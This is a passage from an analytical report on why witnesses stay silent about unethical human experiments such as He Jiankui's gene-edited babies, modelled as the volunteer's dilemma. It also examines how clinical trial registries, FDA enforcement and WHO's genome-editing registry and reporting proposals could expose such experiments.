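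The American advice has drawn criticism too. The Scientist's *Veteran Whistleblowers Advise Other Would-Be Ethical Resisters To Carefully Weigh Personal Consequences* points out that many researchers who followed it lost their careers. In a letter in reply, *Advice to Whistleblowers*, Sharp repeats the critics' charge that the guidance was "facile, even irresponsible".

Vie makes the most careful case against a mandatory duty to report. Supporters usually justify the duty by its good consequences, such as protecting patients and keeping science honest, but Vie argues that these follow only if reporting has a reasonable chance of working. Where a report would probably fail and hurt the person who made it, reporting is praiseworthy but nobody should demand it. On this view, institutions must first make reporting safe and effective. In the European survey, 37 percent of researchers had little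 or no confidence that their university would take a report seriously.

Reporting appears to work more often than Vie suggests. Among those who reported, about a third succeeded outright and another third had a mixed result, typically a penalty that the respondent thought too light. Vie's 20 percent rate of clear success covers all cases, including those of 24 people who took no action and 45 who tried something other than reporting.

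Vie also discusses making reporting mandatory only when people or animals face immediate harm, and leaving it voluntary for offences such as plagiarism. Vie is reluctant to fix a threshold, partly because doing so distracts from a witness's other options. But this compromise seems right for an experiment intended to produce children, because the children can't complain beforehand and nobody can undo the editing.

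### The arithmetic of many witnesses

If *n* people know about a violation and each reports it independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one report is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With 60 people and *p* = 0.05, that is about 95 percent, so total silence would be surprising even if each person were very unlikely to report.

However, the people in He's circle were not independent, because they all relied on him for information, heard similar assurances about ethics approval, and had the same trouble working out whom to tell. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that none of the sixty can find anyone to report to, and that otherwise each has a 10 percent chance of reporting. The average person still has a 5 percent chance of reporting, but the chance of at least one report falls to about 50 percent.

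People may also say nothing because others know too. The psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané called this diffusion of responsibility in their 1968 work on bystanders in emergencies. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann (1985) modeled it as a game, which he named the *Volunteer's Dilemma*.

In the game, each of *n* people gains *b* if anyone reports. Each person who reports loses *c*, which is less than *b*. Everyone decides at the same time without consulting the others. A person who reports is certain to end up with *b* − *c*, while a person who stays silent gets *b* if anyone else reports and nothing otherwise.

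Let *q* be the probability that any one person stays silent. All *n* − 1 others then stay silent with probability *q*^(*n*−1), so silence is worth *b*(1 − *q*^(*n*−1)) on average. If everybody were sure to report, each would do better by keeping quiet, and if everybody were sure to keep quiet, each would do better by reporting. When all behave alike, the only stable point is therefore where the two choices are worth the same:

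*b* − *c* = *b*(1 − *q*^(*n*−1)), so *q* = (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*n*−1))

The chance that nobody at all reports is *q* multiplied by itself *n* times, or (*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n*−1)).

| People who know | Chance that a given person reports (*c*/*b* = 0.5) | Chance that nobody reports (*c*/*b* = 0.5) | Chance that nobody reports (*c*/*b* = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 1% |
| 5 | 16% | 42% | 6% |
| 10 | 7% | 46% | 8% |
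| 60 | 1.2% | 49% | 10% |

In the volunteer's dilemma, adding witnesses makes total silence more likely. *The volunteer's dilemma and the optimal size of a social group* (Archetti, 2009) applies the game to animals that warn each other of predators, and its derivation shows why. Suppose a person loses *c* by reporting and gains *b* if anyone reports. That person is indifferent between reporting and silence only when the chance that everyone else stays silent equals *c*/*b*, however big the group is. The chance that the whole group stays silent is therefore *c*/*b* times the person's own chance of silence, and it rises as the group grows because each person's chance of silence gets closer to 1.

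Most of the increase comes with the first few extra people. Beyond about ten, group size hardly matters, but the cost of reporting still matters a great deal. In this model, someone who knows they are the only witness always reports, because *b* − *c* is greater than zero.

Many of the game's assumptions don't fit the He case. Everyone in the game wants the report made, whereas Ferrell was working to publicise the births and Lombardi had looked for investors. The players know how many others could report, but He's confidants probably did not. One report is always enough in the game, but a real report may go to an office that does nothing. *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025) analyses a more general model in which more effort can gradually raise the chance of success. In that model, adding people can make success either more or less likely.

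Real witnesses can also wait. Weesie (1994), in *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma*, shows that people who can observe each other have to decide how long to wait for somebody else to act. If a pregnancy is under way, a witness who waits can report too late.

Experiments support the theory's predictions about individuals better than its predictions about groups. Diekmann (1993), in *Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game*, gave students in Mannheim the choice, with the cost set at half the benefit. The theory predicted that 50 percent would hold back in pairs and 84 percent in groups of five, but only 39 and 72 percent did. If people choose independently, those rates mean that nobody acts in about 15 percent of pairs and 19 percent of groups of five. The theory predicted a much larger rise, from 25 to 42 percent. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An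 experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma*, also found that people volunteer less in larger groups. But according to *Fact-Finding in Social Networks*, experiments typically don't find that larger groups are more likely to have no volunteer.

One explanation is that some people like to be the one who helps. Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017), in *Let Me, or Let George?*, gave a $10 bonus to all but one member of a group, then let any of the others give up $1 or $4 to help that person. Between 15 and 36 percent volunteered at the first possible moment, depending on the cost and on whether the experimenters would name the donor publicly. A few such people would be enough in a group of sixty. But accusing a colleague is a far greater sacrifice than giving up $4, and about 40 percent refused to give up even that much when nobody else could help.

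### What the causes imply for a reporting channel

Witnesses who don't know whom to tell need a named person or office whose job is to receive reports. The *RePAIR consensus guidelines* on protecting the research record ask institutions to appoint an integrity officer, display the officer's contact details prominently and set up confidential channels. When the research is abroad, whoever receives the report also needs an agreed way to warn somebody with authority there.

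A channel can also make a particular person responsible for reporting. Diekmann tested pairs in which acting cost one player 10 and the other 50, for a benefit of 100. Only 5 percent of the players with the lower cost did not act, compared with 81 percent of their partners. So a laboratory or company adviser whose job explicitly includes reporting might well do it, though everyone else may then leave it to them. The difference in cost probably has to be obvious, because in groups of five where one player's cost was only slightly lower, 70 percent of the players with the lower cost still did not act.

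A stated duty to report addresses confidentiality and loyalty, because a witness can tell a former student that the rules required the report. Its wording should make clear that a promise of confidence doesn't cover a planned experiment that could harm people. The duty should apply as soon as someone learns of a serious plan, even if they think they have talked the researcher out of it. In Diekmann's game, if a person who stays silent suffers a loss *s*, through disgrace or a formal penalty, then *c* − *s* replaces *c* in the formula. With sixty people and *c*/*b* = 0.5, setting *s* at 0.3*b* would cut the chance that everyone stays silent from 49 percent to about 19 percent. That assumes the penalty is credible, which is doubtful when a witness can plausibly claim not to have understood.

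Because people who know about an experiment may doubt that it is real, a reporting channel should require little proof. Someone who thinks there is only an even chance that the experiment is real will value a report at half of *b*. If the burden of reporting is also half of *b*, that person gains nothing by speaking up, even as the only one who knows. A channel can reduce this burden by accepting a question instead of an accusation and doing the checking itself. Porteus could then have passed on He's claim that a hospital had approved the experiment and left the recipient to check with the hospital. To limit the harm from mistaken reports, the first inquiry should be confidential and cover only facts that someone can check quickly.

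## What clinical trial registries catch and what they miss

Researchers supply the information in a trial registry and anyone can look it up, so the registry doesn't depend on a witness coming forward. But journal editors and lawmakers made registration compulsory mainly to stop companies from hiding disappointing results, and registries do that better than they expose forbidden experiments.

### Why registration became compulsory

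If a company runs ten trials of a drug and publishes only the three that went well, doctors will think too highly of the drug. In June 2004 New York's attorney general sued GlaxoSmithKline, accusing the company of concealing unfavourable trials of the antidepressant paroxetine in children and adolescents. That September the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose members run several leading general medical journals, announced a registration requirement for trials that began enrolling after 1 July 2005. The editors would consider a paper on such a trial only if the researchers had registered it before the first participant enrolled.

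An early registry entry shows that a trial exists, so others can notice if the results never appear. It also records the primary outcome, the main measure the researchers will use to judge the treatment, which makes it harder for them to switch later to whichever measure came out best.

Journal editors could only refuse to publish unregistered trials. The US Congress added a legal duty to register in section 801 of the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007. The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's ethical code for research on people, began requiring registration of clinical trials in 2008. The association extended the requirement to all research on human subjects in 2013.

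| Rule | What it covers | Deadline for registering | Consequence of ignoring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal editors' condition | Clinical trials | Before the first participant enrols | Member journals refuse the paper |
| US law of 2007 | Most later-stage trials of drugs and devices with a link to the United States | 21 days after the first participant enrols | Official notices, fines, loss of federal grants |
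| Declaration of Helsinki | All research on human subjects, since 2013 | Before the first participant enrols | None of its own |

The editors' condition gives researchers no reason to register if they don't care about publishing in a good journal. He Jiankui registered only because he did care about that.

### How a trial gets into a registry

In the United States, a trial's "responsible party" must first determine whether the law covers the trial. This is normally the sponsor, who may delegate the duty to the lead investigator. According to *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* (2026), a guide by the law firm King & Spalding, the study must compare a drug, biological product or device with something else, which for a drug can be a participant's own earlier condition. The study must also have a site in the United States, run under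 an FDA permission for investigational products, or use a product made in the United States and exported for the study.

The law exempts phase 1 drug trials, which are small early tests mainly of safety, and small feasibility studies of devices. The exemption is easier to defend in a law about selective publication, since phase 1 trials provide little evidence about whether a drug works. But it leaves out many of the first experiments on people, whose risks are often the least understood.

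American law gives the responsible party until 21 days after the first participant enrols to submit the trial's entry to ClinicalTrials.gov, the American registry. Participants count as enrolled once they agree to take part after the consent process. A trial can therefore comply with the law and still be registered retrospectively by the journal editors' standard. Even when the responsible party complies, the public may first hear of a trial after someone has received the treatment.

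Results are generally due within a year after the last participant is examined or treated for the primary outcome. A sponsor can delay reporting for up to two more years while it develops a product or seeks approval for it. It can also request an extension for good cause, such as a natural disaster, or a waiver in extraordinary circumstances.

The World Health Organization (WHO) standard list of what a registry entry should contain now has 24 items, including the funder, the sponsor, contact details, the countries of recruitment, the condition, the treatment, who may join, the date of first enrolment, the target number of participants and the outcomes. The original 20-item list did not include ethics review, which WHO added later along with the completion date, a summary of results and plans for sharing data. The omission fits the purpose of the early rules, because a reader checking for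 selective publication needs the outcomes more than the name of an ethics committee.

At ClinicalTrials.gov, National Library of Medicine staff review each submission for apparent errors, gaps and contradictions, but they don't visit the clinic or judge the science. Practice varies elsewhere. *Human Genome Editing* (2021), a set of recommendations from a WHO expert committee, notes that some registries don't require ethics approval before registration.

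National and regional registries send copies of their entries to WHO's International Clinical Trials Registry Platform, which combines them into one searchable database. Researchers can't register trials there directly. The platform lets someone in London find a trial in Shenzhen without knowing which registry to search, but its information is no more reliable than what the original registry accepted.

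### Late, altered and missing entries

Registry dates show when researchers registered a trial and when they say enrolment began, so anyone can spot late registration if the enrolment date is true. ClinicalTrials.gov also keeps earlier versions of each entry, so readers can see whether the researchers changed the primary outcome during the trial.

A registry reveals changed outcomes only if someone compares the published trial with its registered plan. Goldacre and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals against their registry entries or protocols. They found that 58 had left out planned outcomes or added new ones without disclosing it, and wrote to the journals about each. The journals published 23 of the letters. All five had endorsed guidelines against this kind of switching, and their editors had access to the information that exposed it.

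An investigator looking for an unregistered trial has to work back from another record, because the registry has no entry for it.

The easiest way to check trial registration is to start from published papers. In *Comparison of Registered and Published Primary Outcomes in Randomized Controlled Trials*, Mathieu and colleagues (2009) looked for the registry entries of 323 trial reports from 2008 in cardiology, rheumatology and gastroenterology. They found no registration for 28 percent. Another 15 percent had registered only after the trial was over, and 12 percent had registered in time but without a clear primary outcome. Fewer than half met the study's lenient standard, which required only that a trial register a clear primary outcome at any time before it ended.

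Trinquart, Dunn and Bourgeois (2018), in *Registration of published randomized trials*, pooled 40 comparisons of published trials with registry records, covering 8,773 trials. About 53 percent of the trials were registered. In the 24 comparisons that reported timing, only about 20 percent were registered prospectively. Compliance improved over the years and was higher among larger trials and industry-supported trials.

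Al-Durra and colleagues (2020), in *Prospective registration and reporting of trial number in randomised clinical trials*, examined 10,500 papers from 2018. About 71 percent gave a registration number. Of the 7,218 trials whose timing they assessed, 42 percent were registered prospectively. Some of the 29 percent of papers without a number may still describe registered trials.

Because non-compliance is so common, a missing entry is only weak evidence that an experiment is illicit. Suppose that one trial in 1,000 is illicit, that no illicit trial is registered, and that 47 percent of legitimate trials are also unregistered. An unregistered trial then has about a 1 in 470 chance of being illicit, only around twice the chance for a randomly chosen trial. If just 6 percent of legitimate trials were unregistered, the chance would be about 1 in 60, which might justify a phone call. Enforcing registration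 among ordinary researchers would therefore make the registry better at detecting the rare dangerous researcher, even if that researcher never registered.

That lower figure may be realistic for trials approved by an ethics committee. *Nonregistration, discontinuation, and nonpublication of randomized trials* (Speich et al., 2022) followed 326 randomised trials that committees in Switzerland, Germany, Canada and the United Kingdom had approved in 2012, and found that about 6 percent were never registered. Starting from approvals catches unpublished trials, which a search of journals can't do, but it misses researchers who avoided the committee.

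Some authorities have combined approval and registration. Since 2022, Britain's Health Research Authority has arranged registration for new trials of medicines as part of its approval process. In the European Union, sponsors apply for permission to test a medicine through the same system that publishes the trial's details. These arrangements should nearly eliminate accidental non-registration among the trials they cover and make a missing entry a more serious warning sign.

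Registration doesn't make researchers report what they found. *European Medicines Agency takes multiple steps to improve clinical trial reporting* (Bruckner, 2026) cites an academic study that found half of all trials of medicines in Europe were breaking a new transparency law. Twenty health groups complained to the European Medicines Agency in June 2026. The agency announced measures in July and had begun to carry them out by November.

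If only one company makes an experimental drug, it could also use its shipping records to identify recipients and ask each for a trial registration number. This would do little about researchers who make the product themselves. Halford created his own vaccine virus, and He Jiankui's team edited embryos with a widely used laboratory tool.

Advertising can also expose an unregistered trial, because clinics need to attract customers. *Untested, unproven, and unethical*, a study of stem cell treatments in Australia, found at least 17 private clinics offering them for a wide range of diseases. One clinic's website referred to ongoing clinical trials that did not appear in a registry. Others mentioned trials that had not progressed in more than three years. A reader could discover this in minutes by comparing the website with the registry, but patients rarely know to do so.

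### The herpes vaccine trial on St. Kitts

William Halford's 2016 trial had no registry entry. Many participants were Americans who flew to St. Kitts for the injections. The government of St. Kitts and Nevis later said that nobody had approached its health ministry about the trial.

American law may not have required Halford to register his trial. The injections took place abroad and without FDA permission, so the requirement could have applied only if the vaccine was made in the United States and exported. Even then, a first test in 20 people would probably have counted as phase 1, which is exempt. The same exemption may have covered the earlier injections in Illinois hotel rooms. The Declaration of Helsinki did call for registration, but it has no inspectors and no power to fine anyone.

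KFF Health News reports that the trial came to light because people talked about it and reporters asked questions. Anyone who had heard of it could have searched ClinicalTrials.gov and found no entry, but phase 1 trials were exempt from registration, so a missing entry did not prove a violation. A survey of published trials would also have missed it, because peer reviewers had rejected Halford's paper.

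The missing ethics approval was much stronger evidence. A registry could have helped if the people he was recruiting had expected to see an entry with the ethics committee's name and a phone number. Some would still have gone ahead, since they wanted the vaccine and distrusted the FDA. But a worried relative or a participant's doctor might have called.

### Enforcement in the United States

The FDA's largest enforcement effort concerns missing results. At the end of March 2026, it wrote to over 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials on the registry. Its analysis found that 29.6 percent of the trials that very probably fell under the law had no results on ClinicalTrials.gov (FDA, 2026). Marty Makary, the commissioner at the time, accused companies of "suppressing unfavorable clinical trial results".

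TranspariMED's *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities over missing clinical trial results* (2026), citing the magazine Undark, reports that the FDA found these trials by searching ClinicalTrials.gov for trials that were more than a year past their primary completion date and had no results. This search can't find unregistered trials, so the 29.6 percent figure can't be used to estimate how many of those exist.

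The figure is uncertain even as a measure of missing results. An independent tracking tool puts the share at 21.5 percent. TranspariMED, which campaigns for trial results to be reported, blames the uncertainty on the way Congress wrote the law, because officials have to search each trial's files to tell whether it is covered. It also doubts that deliberate concealment is the main problem at universities, where writing up a treatment that didn't work does little for a researcher's career.

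Foley & Lardner's *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement* (2026) points out that the messages were reminders with no legal force. Formal enforcement starts with a pre-notice, which describes the apparent violation and gives the recipient 30 days to fix it. If the recipient doesn't, the FDA can issue a notice of noncompliance, and after another 30 days it can seek a fine. McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data* (2026) gives the maximum as $10,000 for all the violations in one proceeding, plus $10,000 for each further day of delay, so a year's delay could cost more than $3.6 million.

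From 2013 to April 2026, the FDA issued 232 pre-notices, an average of fewer than 20 a year, and eight notices of noncompliance. It imposed no fines. For the seven notices with dates in the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov - Notices of Noncompliance and Civil Money Penalty Actions*, the agency took between nine months and just over two years to follow the pre-notice with a notice.

The FDA can pursue failures to register a trial, but it seems to do so very rarely. FDA's *Pre-Notices for Potential Noncompliance* lists about 150 recipients up to March 2024, all but two with a registry number. The two entries without one, from 2016 and 2021, may involve unregistered trials, but the missing numbers don't prove it. All eight formal notices concern trials with a registry number.

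Russo (2026), in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data reporting*, reports that the FDA wrote to two companies, Duchesnay and Addex, in October 2026 about results they had failed to submit. The FDA sent Duchesnay a pre-notice about a trial of a drug for nausea in pregnant adolescents, so the October letter to the company may well be a formal notice. If both letters are formal notices, the total has risen to ten. TranspariMED, which updated its account on 2 November, still reports no fines.

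Experts disagree about whether reminders work without fines. Till Bruckner, who founded TranspariMED and had urged the FDA to send them, expects hundreds of missing results to appear and says that similar nudges from European regulators have been highly effective. The law professor Christopher Morten worries that the effort is "more symbolic than substantive", and Holly Fernandez Lynch of the University of Pennsylvania wants the FDA to start imposing fines.

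Universities Allied for Essential Medicines (UAEM), a group that had petitioned the FDA to fine offenders, pressed 39 sponsors with poor records to report their results. UAEM's *FDAAA 801 Compliance Outreach and Impact Analysis* (2026) reports that compliance rose by an average of 2.17 percent between December 2025 and March 2026, though some sponsors got worse. That change is small and might have happened without the campaign. A letter from a regulator that can impose fines may have more effect than one from campaigners, but that advantage may fade once recipients notice that the regulator has never fined anyone.

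Even regular fines for late results would help detect forbidden experiments only indirectly, by making registries more complete and a missing entry more suspicious. The FDA would still have to learn about the offender in some other way, through an inspection or a complaint.

### How clinics used registration to look legitimate

Some clinics register willingly, because an entry on a government website helps them sell unproven treatments. They typically offer injections of a patient's own cells, often from fat or bone marrow, for conditions where there is no good evidence that the cells work.

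In *ClinicalTrials.gov, stem cells and 'pay-to-participate' clinical studies* (2017), Leigh Turner, a bioethicist then at the University of Minnesota, documented registered stem cell studies that charged participants. According to the blog DNA Science, Turner searched the registry for "stem cells" together with phrases such as "patient-funded" and "self-funded". Very few genuine trials charge participants, so a fee is a warning sign. The search would have missed clinics that did not mention their fees, and many of the entries Turner examined did not disclose them.

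EuroStemCell's *U.S. Businesses using ClinicalTrials.gov to market unproven and unlicensed stem cell interventions* summarises two legal problems that Turner identified. The studies described preparing cells in ways that lead the FDA to treat them as drugs or biological products, so the clinics should have gone through FDA review before starting a trial. They also needed the agency's permission to charge participants, and apparently did not have it. The registry listed the studies despite both problems.

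Three women with macular degeneration, a disease that destroys central vision, each paid $5,000 for stem cell injections in what they believed was a registered trial, and went legally blind afterward. *Responsible Translation of Stem Cell Research* cites a New England Journal of Medicine report that the clinic treated both eyes at once, which is unusual and unsafe, and that no clinical trial had ever tested the procedure. ClinicalTrials.gov had an entry with a number the women could look up. Patients, relatives and friends account for about 42 percent of the registry's use and are the least able to tell a real trial from an advertisement.

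WHO's committee described the same abuse in 2021. It found that unscrupulous clinics had registered procedures with little or no scientific justification, and it found little evidence that the clinics would ever carry out a trial.

Charging participants is apparently common in trials of therapies that use patients' own cells. *Clinical use of autologous cell-based therapies in an evolving regulatory landscape*, a survey of patients who had received such therapies, found that 41 people, or 91 percent of those treated in a clinical trial, had paid to take part. The researchers suspect that many of the doctors were running trials mainly to comply with regulations. If so, stricter rules on selling treatments may lead clinics to call their customers research participants.

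Turner wanted ClinicalTrials.gov to check, before accepting a study, that the study had an ethics committee's approval and, where the law required it, the FDA's permission. *NIH Considers Action on Pay-to-Participate Trials* (2017) reports that the NIH, whose library runs the registry, was considering what to do. A June 2019 post on the medical blog Respectful Insolence (2019) said that little or nothing had changed and that clinics were still abusing the registry.

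The most visible response has been a disclaimer on ClinicalTrials.gov, which now tells visitors that the government does not review or approve the safety and science of every study listed. Sponsors must also state whether a study involves an FDA-regulated product and give the status of its ethics review. These fields prompt an honest sponsor to check the rules, but a clinic can fill them in falsely. To carry out the screening that Turner proposed, someone would have to compare the answers with the FDA's files. That seems feasible for American trials, since the NIH and the FDA belong to the same government department, but the FDA has no files on most trials conducted entirely abroad.

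Stricter screening makes rule-breaking harder to detect. Turner could find the clinics because the registry had accepted their studies, and Regalado found He's experiment because the Chinese registry left the entry online while its staff asked about the missing information. If the registries had silently rejected these submissions, patients would have seen fewer misleading entries, but outsiders would not have seen the evidence. A registry can avoid much of this tradeoff by keeping a doubtful entry public, clearly marking it as unverified, and passing it to a regulator.

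## The World Health Organization's registry and reporting mechanism for genome editing

A suspicious or missing registry entry is useful only if someone is looking for it and has a place to report it. After gene-edited babies were born in China, WHO set out to provide both for genome editing. It appointed an advisory committee of 18 experts in December 2018 and opened a dedicated registry in 2019. After two years of work, the committee proposed improving the registry and creating an international reporting channel. The channel, which it recommended in July 2021, does not appear to exist yet.

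### The registry WHO built

The committee asked for a registry at its first meeting, in March 2019, and WHO announced the launch on 29 August, as Mezher (2019) reported in *WHO Launches Registry for Gene Editing Studies*. WHO could move that fast because the registry selects editing trials from WHO's existing trial platform and needs no new data collection. A trial that never entered a national or regional registry is therefore missing from this one too.

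According to Pink Sheet's *WHO OKs New Genome Editing Registry, Calls For Governance Framework*, the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, an industry group, was pleased that the registry would burden developers less than the group had first expected.

The registry covers all techniques for editing human genes, including newer ones such as base editing, which changes single letters of DNA. WHO's descriptions of the registry differ on whether it covers heritable editing. *Human Genome Editing Registry*, the registry's web page, lists any proposed clinical trial on embryos or germline cells as within the registry's scope, with a note that including such trials does not mean endorsing them. The committee's 2021 recommendations describe a registry focused on somatic trials that should add heritable ones if an authority approves them. Under that narrower description, the registry would not include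 an unapproved attempt to make gene-edited babies.

WHO calls failure to register "a fundamental violation of the principle of responsible stewardship of science", but attaches no penalty. The access page, WHO's *Human Genome Editing (HGE) Registry*, carries a disclaimer that WHO does not endorse the listed trials and is not responsible for their accuracy. The database is useful for looking up a trial that somebody already suspects, but an entry doesn't show that anyone at WHO has examined the trial.

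The first phase was meant as a pilot. In a planned second phase, the registry would also cover laboratory research on human embryos, and on germline cells that researchers use to make eggs or sperm and then embryos, even if nobody intends a pregnancy.

### What the committee wanted to add

By 2021 the committee had seen stem cell clinics use trial registries to look respectable, and it worried that an unmonitored list of editing trials would be open to the same abuse. It asked WHO to list somatic editing trials only after the appropriate ethics committee had approved them. National registries would have to collect the approval details in a form that was easy to translate.

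The committee also wanted national registries to tag every such trial with a common keyword, such as "human genome editing", because searches for the names of older techniques will miss new ones. A keyword would fix this for honest researchers with almost no extra work. It would do little to expose researchers who want to hide their work, since the person registering a trial also describes it. Chen and colleagues note that He Jiankui's consent form called his project AIDS vaccine research.

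The most useful proposal was probably a small expert panel to read the entries regularly and highlight trials of concern. It would work like a peer-review panel and adapt WHO's existing standards for trial registries to genome editing. The committee asked for careful attention to conflicts of interest. These could be hard to avoid in such a small field, where several leading scientists had business or personal ties to He.

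The committee wanted WHO to announce publicly when a trial raised concerns by failing the registry's inclusion criteria. A public warning would give reporters and regulators a record to follow up, which a silent rejection would not.

The committee recommended a separate registry for basic and preclinical research, because trial registries are not designed for it. Scientists would develop the registry with WHO's support, and funders, journals and professional societies would help implement it, but it still needed a host organisation. The committee justified it mainly as a way to avoid duplicated work and share good protocols. It might also give earlier warning of rule-breaking, because a team that hopes to edit embryos for a pregnancy will normally practise on embryos in the laboratory first, and a funder or journal could ask for the registration number of that work.

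The registry would not catch a researcher who registers nothing. Medical Xpress' *UN calls for global database of human gene editing research* (2021) reports that the committee accepted that making studies public would not necessarily stop unprincipled scientists. Its second tool, a reporting mechanism, was for people who hear about an experiment.

### A place to take a concern

The committee recommended "an accessible mechanism for confidential reporting" of human genome editing that may be illegal, unregistered, unethical or unsafe. The mechanism should have a clear reporting system, a transparent process for investigations, and support and protection for those who raise concerns. Because it covers unregistered work, someone who could not find a trial in the registry would have grounds to report it, even without knowing whether the trial broke a law.

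At least at first, reports would go to WHO, which would pass each one to the partner best able to investigate or discipline the researcher. That could be a national regulator, a health ministry, an academy of science, a journal, a professional society or a funder. So a witness in California would not have to work out which office in Shenzhen handles fertility clinics. The recommendation sets no deadline for WHO to pass on a report or for the partner to reply, and it does not settle what WHO should do if the partner never answers.

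The committee wanted a network because it thought no single organisation was well placed to cover every country and every kind of violation. A funder can withdraw money but cannot inspect a private clinic, and a regulator has no authority abroad. Cost was another reason, because the committee had found that every model it considered for a permanent international body to govern genome editing, including the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, would need far more money than anyone was then spending on the problem. It noted little appetite for new mechanisms, partly for lack of resources, and suggested building on existing ones.

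It also wanted the channel to eventually take reports about emerging technologies in general, not just genome editing. That seems sensible, because heritable editing alone might produce only a few reports a year, and an office with so little work could easily lose its staff.

The committee had doubts about the word "whistleblowing". Advocates of whistleblowing had introduced the term to replace insults such as "rat" and "traitor", but the committee thought it had since become pejorative itself. It suggested "speaking up" instead, which the World Anti-Doping Agency already uses for its reporting site. The committee also mentioned that the term had technical limitations, but did not explain them. One possible difficulty is that research on whistleblowing usually concerns people who report their own organisation, whereas most of the scientists who knew about He's experiment worked elsewhere.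 Chen and colleagues conclude that a report from one of these scientists would not strictly have been a standard case of whistleblowing. This could matter if a foreign adviser reads the word on a website and decides that the channel is for employees.

### Two earlier proposals

Schaefer, a co-author of the paper by Chen and colleagues, had already argued for an international channel before the WHO committee finished its work. In *International Reporting Mechanism for Unethical Germline Gene Editing Experiments Is Needed*, Schaefer, Labude and colleagues (2020) argue that revealing an experiment like He's is part of a scientist's responsibility to keep research trustworthy, but that people who learned of it from abroad had no obvious body to approach. The channel they propose would help scientists fulfil a duty they already have. The WHO recommendation creates no duty to report and relies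 on a change of culture.

Chen and colleagues add that researchers may take the lack of a reporting channel as a sign that the scientific community tolerates such conduct. They expect a channel to solve only part of the problem, because scientists would still be used to keeping quiet about each other's work.

In the other proposal, Recommendation 11, the National Academies and the Royal Society's 2020 commission on heritable editing called for an international mechanism through which concerns about such editing "can be received, transmitted to relevant national authorities, and publicly disclosed". The WHO committee's version covers more kinds of editing but does not commit anyone to publishing a concern.

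| | Commission's Recommendation 11 (2020) | WHO committee (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| What people could report | Heritable editing that departs from guidelines or recommended standards | Any human genome editing that may be illegal, unregistered, unethical or unsafe |
| Who receives the report | An international body, not named | WHO, at least initially |
| Who investigates | National regulators, where they exist | The most suitable partner in the network |
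| Protection for the person reporting | Anonymity | Confidential reporting, with support and protection |
| What the public learns | The concern, but no details before an investigation | How investigations work; no promise to publish individual concerns |

The recipient of a confidential report knows who sent it and can ask follow-up questions, which may be impossible with an anonymous report unless the system allows messages in both directions.

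Neither arrangement hides a source well when few people know the secret. He Jiankui kept track of who supported his plans. If officials had questioned him the week after he visited Porteus, he could have made a good guess at who had reported him. Several people heard about the pregnancy in April 2018, so WHO could have passed that news on with less risk of exposing any of them.

### Confidential reports and public warnings

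Chen and colleagues give two reasons why scientific correspondence should usually stay private. Scientists discuss ideas less honestly if their remarks may be made public out of context, and rivals can steal unfinished work. They don't think these reasons give scientists an absolute right to privacy. Scientists' letters have no general legal privilege like the one between doctor and patient, and in their view a plan to edit embryos for a pregnancy is serious enough to override the usual presumption of privacy.

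Confidential reporting also changes what people can reasonably ask of a witness. On a common moral view, people ought to prevent serious harm when they can do so with little sacrifice. Chen and colleagues set this "duty of easy rescue" aside in the He case, because a scientist who spoke out might have become known as a troublemaker and lost collaborators. A channel that protected the sender's name would remove much of that risk, and the duty might then apply.

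The argument for making concerns public is that governments can ignore a private letter. He Jiankui's trial ended once the world knew about it, and no confidential warning has had a comparable effect. The National Academies and the Royal Society tried to combine confidentiality with publicity by allowing disclosure only after an investigation, which national regulators would carry out where they exist. In a country without such a regulator, perhaps nobody would investigate, and the concern could stay secret indefinitely. The same could happen if a regulator chose not to investigate. The WHO committee offers a partial solution. It thought genome editing research should not take place in countries without a policy on it, so WHO could object to an experiment in such a country without waiting for a local finding.

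A time limit would be a reasonable compromise. The recipient could keep a report confidential for a fixed period, then publish the basic facts, without the sender's name, if the responsible authority had neither replied nor started an inquiry. For a planned embryo transfer, the period would have to be a few weeks at most. Some false accusations would become public, but fewer than if the channel published everything, and the accused could answer first.

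### How the tools would have handled the He case

He Jiankui registered his trial on 8 November 2018, by most accounts after the twins were born. A registry that relied on him to enter the trial would therefore have been too late to prevent the birth, however well it was run. At best, an expert panel that read new entries every week could have raised the alarm a couple of weeks before Regalado's article appeared.

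A requirement for ethics approval would not have stopped the entry either if the registry accepted documents at face value. He Jiankui had a signed approval form, though the hospital later suspected forgery. The registry's staff would have had to contact the hospital and ask whether its committee had met. Even then, they might have received a false confirmation if they reached the wrong person, since the committee's chair was a former director of He's company. A local health authority with access to the committee's minutes would have been a better source.

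Requiring the Chinese registry to verify the approval before publishing anything could have made things worse. Regalado would not have found the documents, and the news would probably not have come out until He's own publicity campaign. Publicly flagging doubtful trials, as the committee suggested, would have avoided this, as long as the warning appeared promptly and included enough detail for a reporter to follow up.

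The reporting channel might have helped more, because people knew about the plan long before He registered anything. When Porteus heard of it in January or February 2018, he could have told WHO that a named scientist in Shenzhen planned to implant edited embryos and said a hospital had approved the plan. WHO could have passed this to China's national health authority. At the time, according to the National Academies and the Royal Society, Chinese hospitals needed a certificate from the health ministry to offer assisted reproduction, and the law required them to have an ethics committee. An official could have found out, perhaps within a day, whether the hospital held a certificate and whether its committee had approved He's application.

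The legal position was less clear. Chinese guidelines from 2003 ruled out implanting a genetically modified embryo, but they weren't legally binding, as Chen and colleagues point out. To stop the trial, an official would probably have relied on the rules for fertility treatment and ethics review. By April a woman was pregnant with the twins, so even a report made on the day of Porteus's conversation would have left at most three months to act before the pregnancy.

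Mello had stronger evidence by then, because He Jiankui had told him in writing about a pregnancy. A report from Mello could not have prevented that pregnancy, but WHO could have asked the Chinese authorities to make sure the mother had independent medical care and to stop further embryo transfers. Chen and colleagues think earlier disclosure could have prevented the pregnancy that led to a third child.

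A reporting channel gives researchers a place to report concerns, but it doesn't make them want to report. Mello, who had asked to hear no more, would have been less likely to use the channel than Porteus, who later regretted not having raised the alarm.

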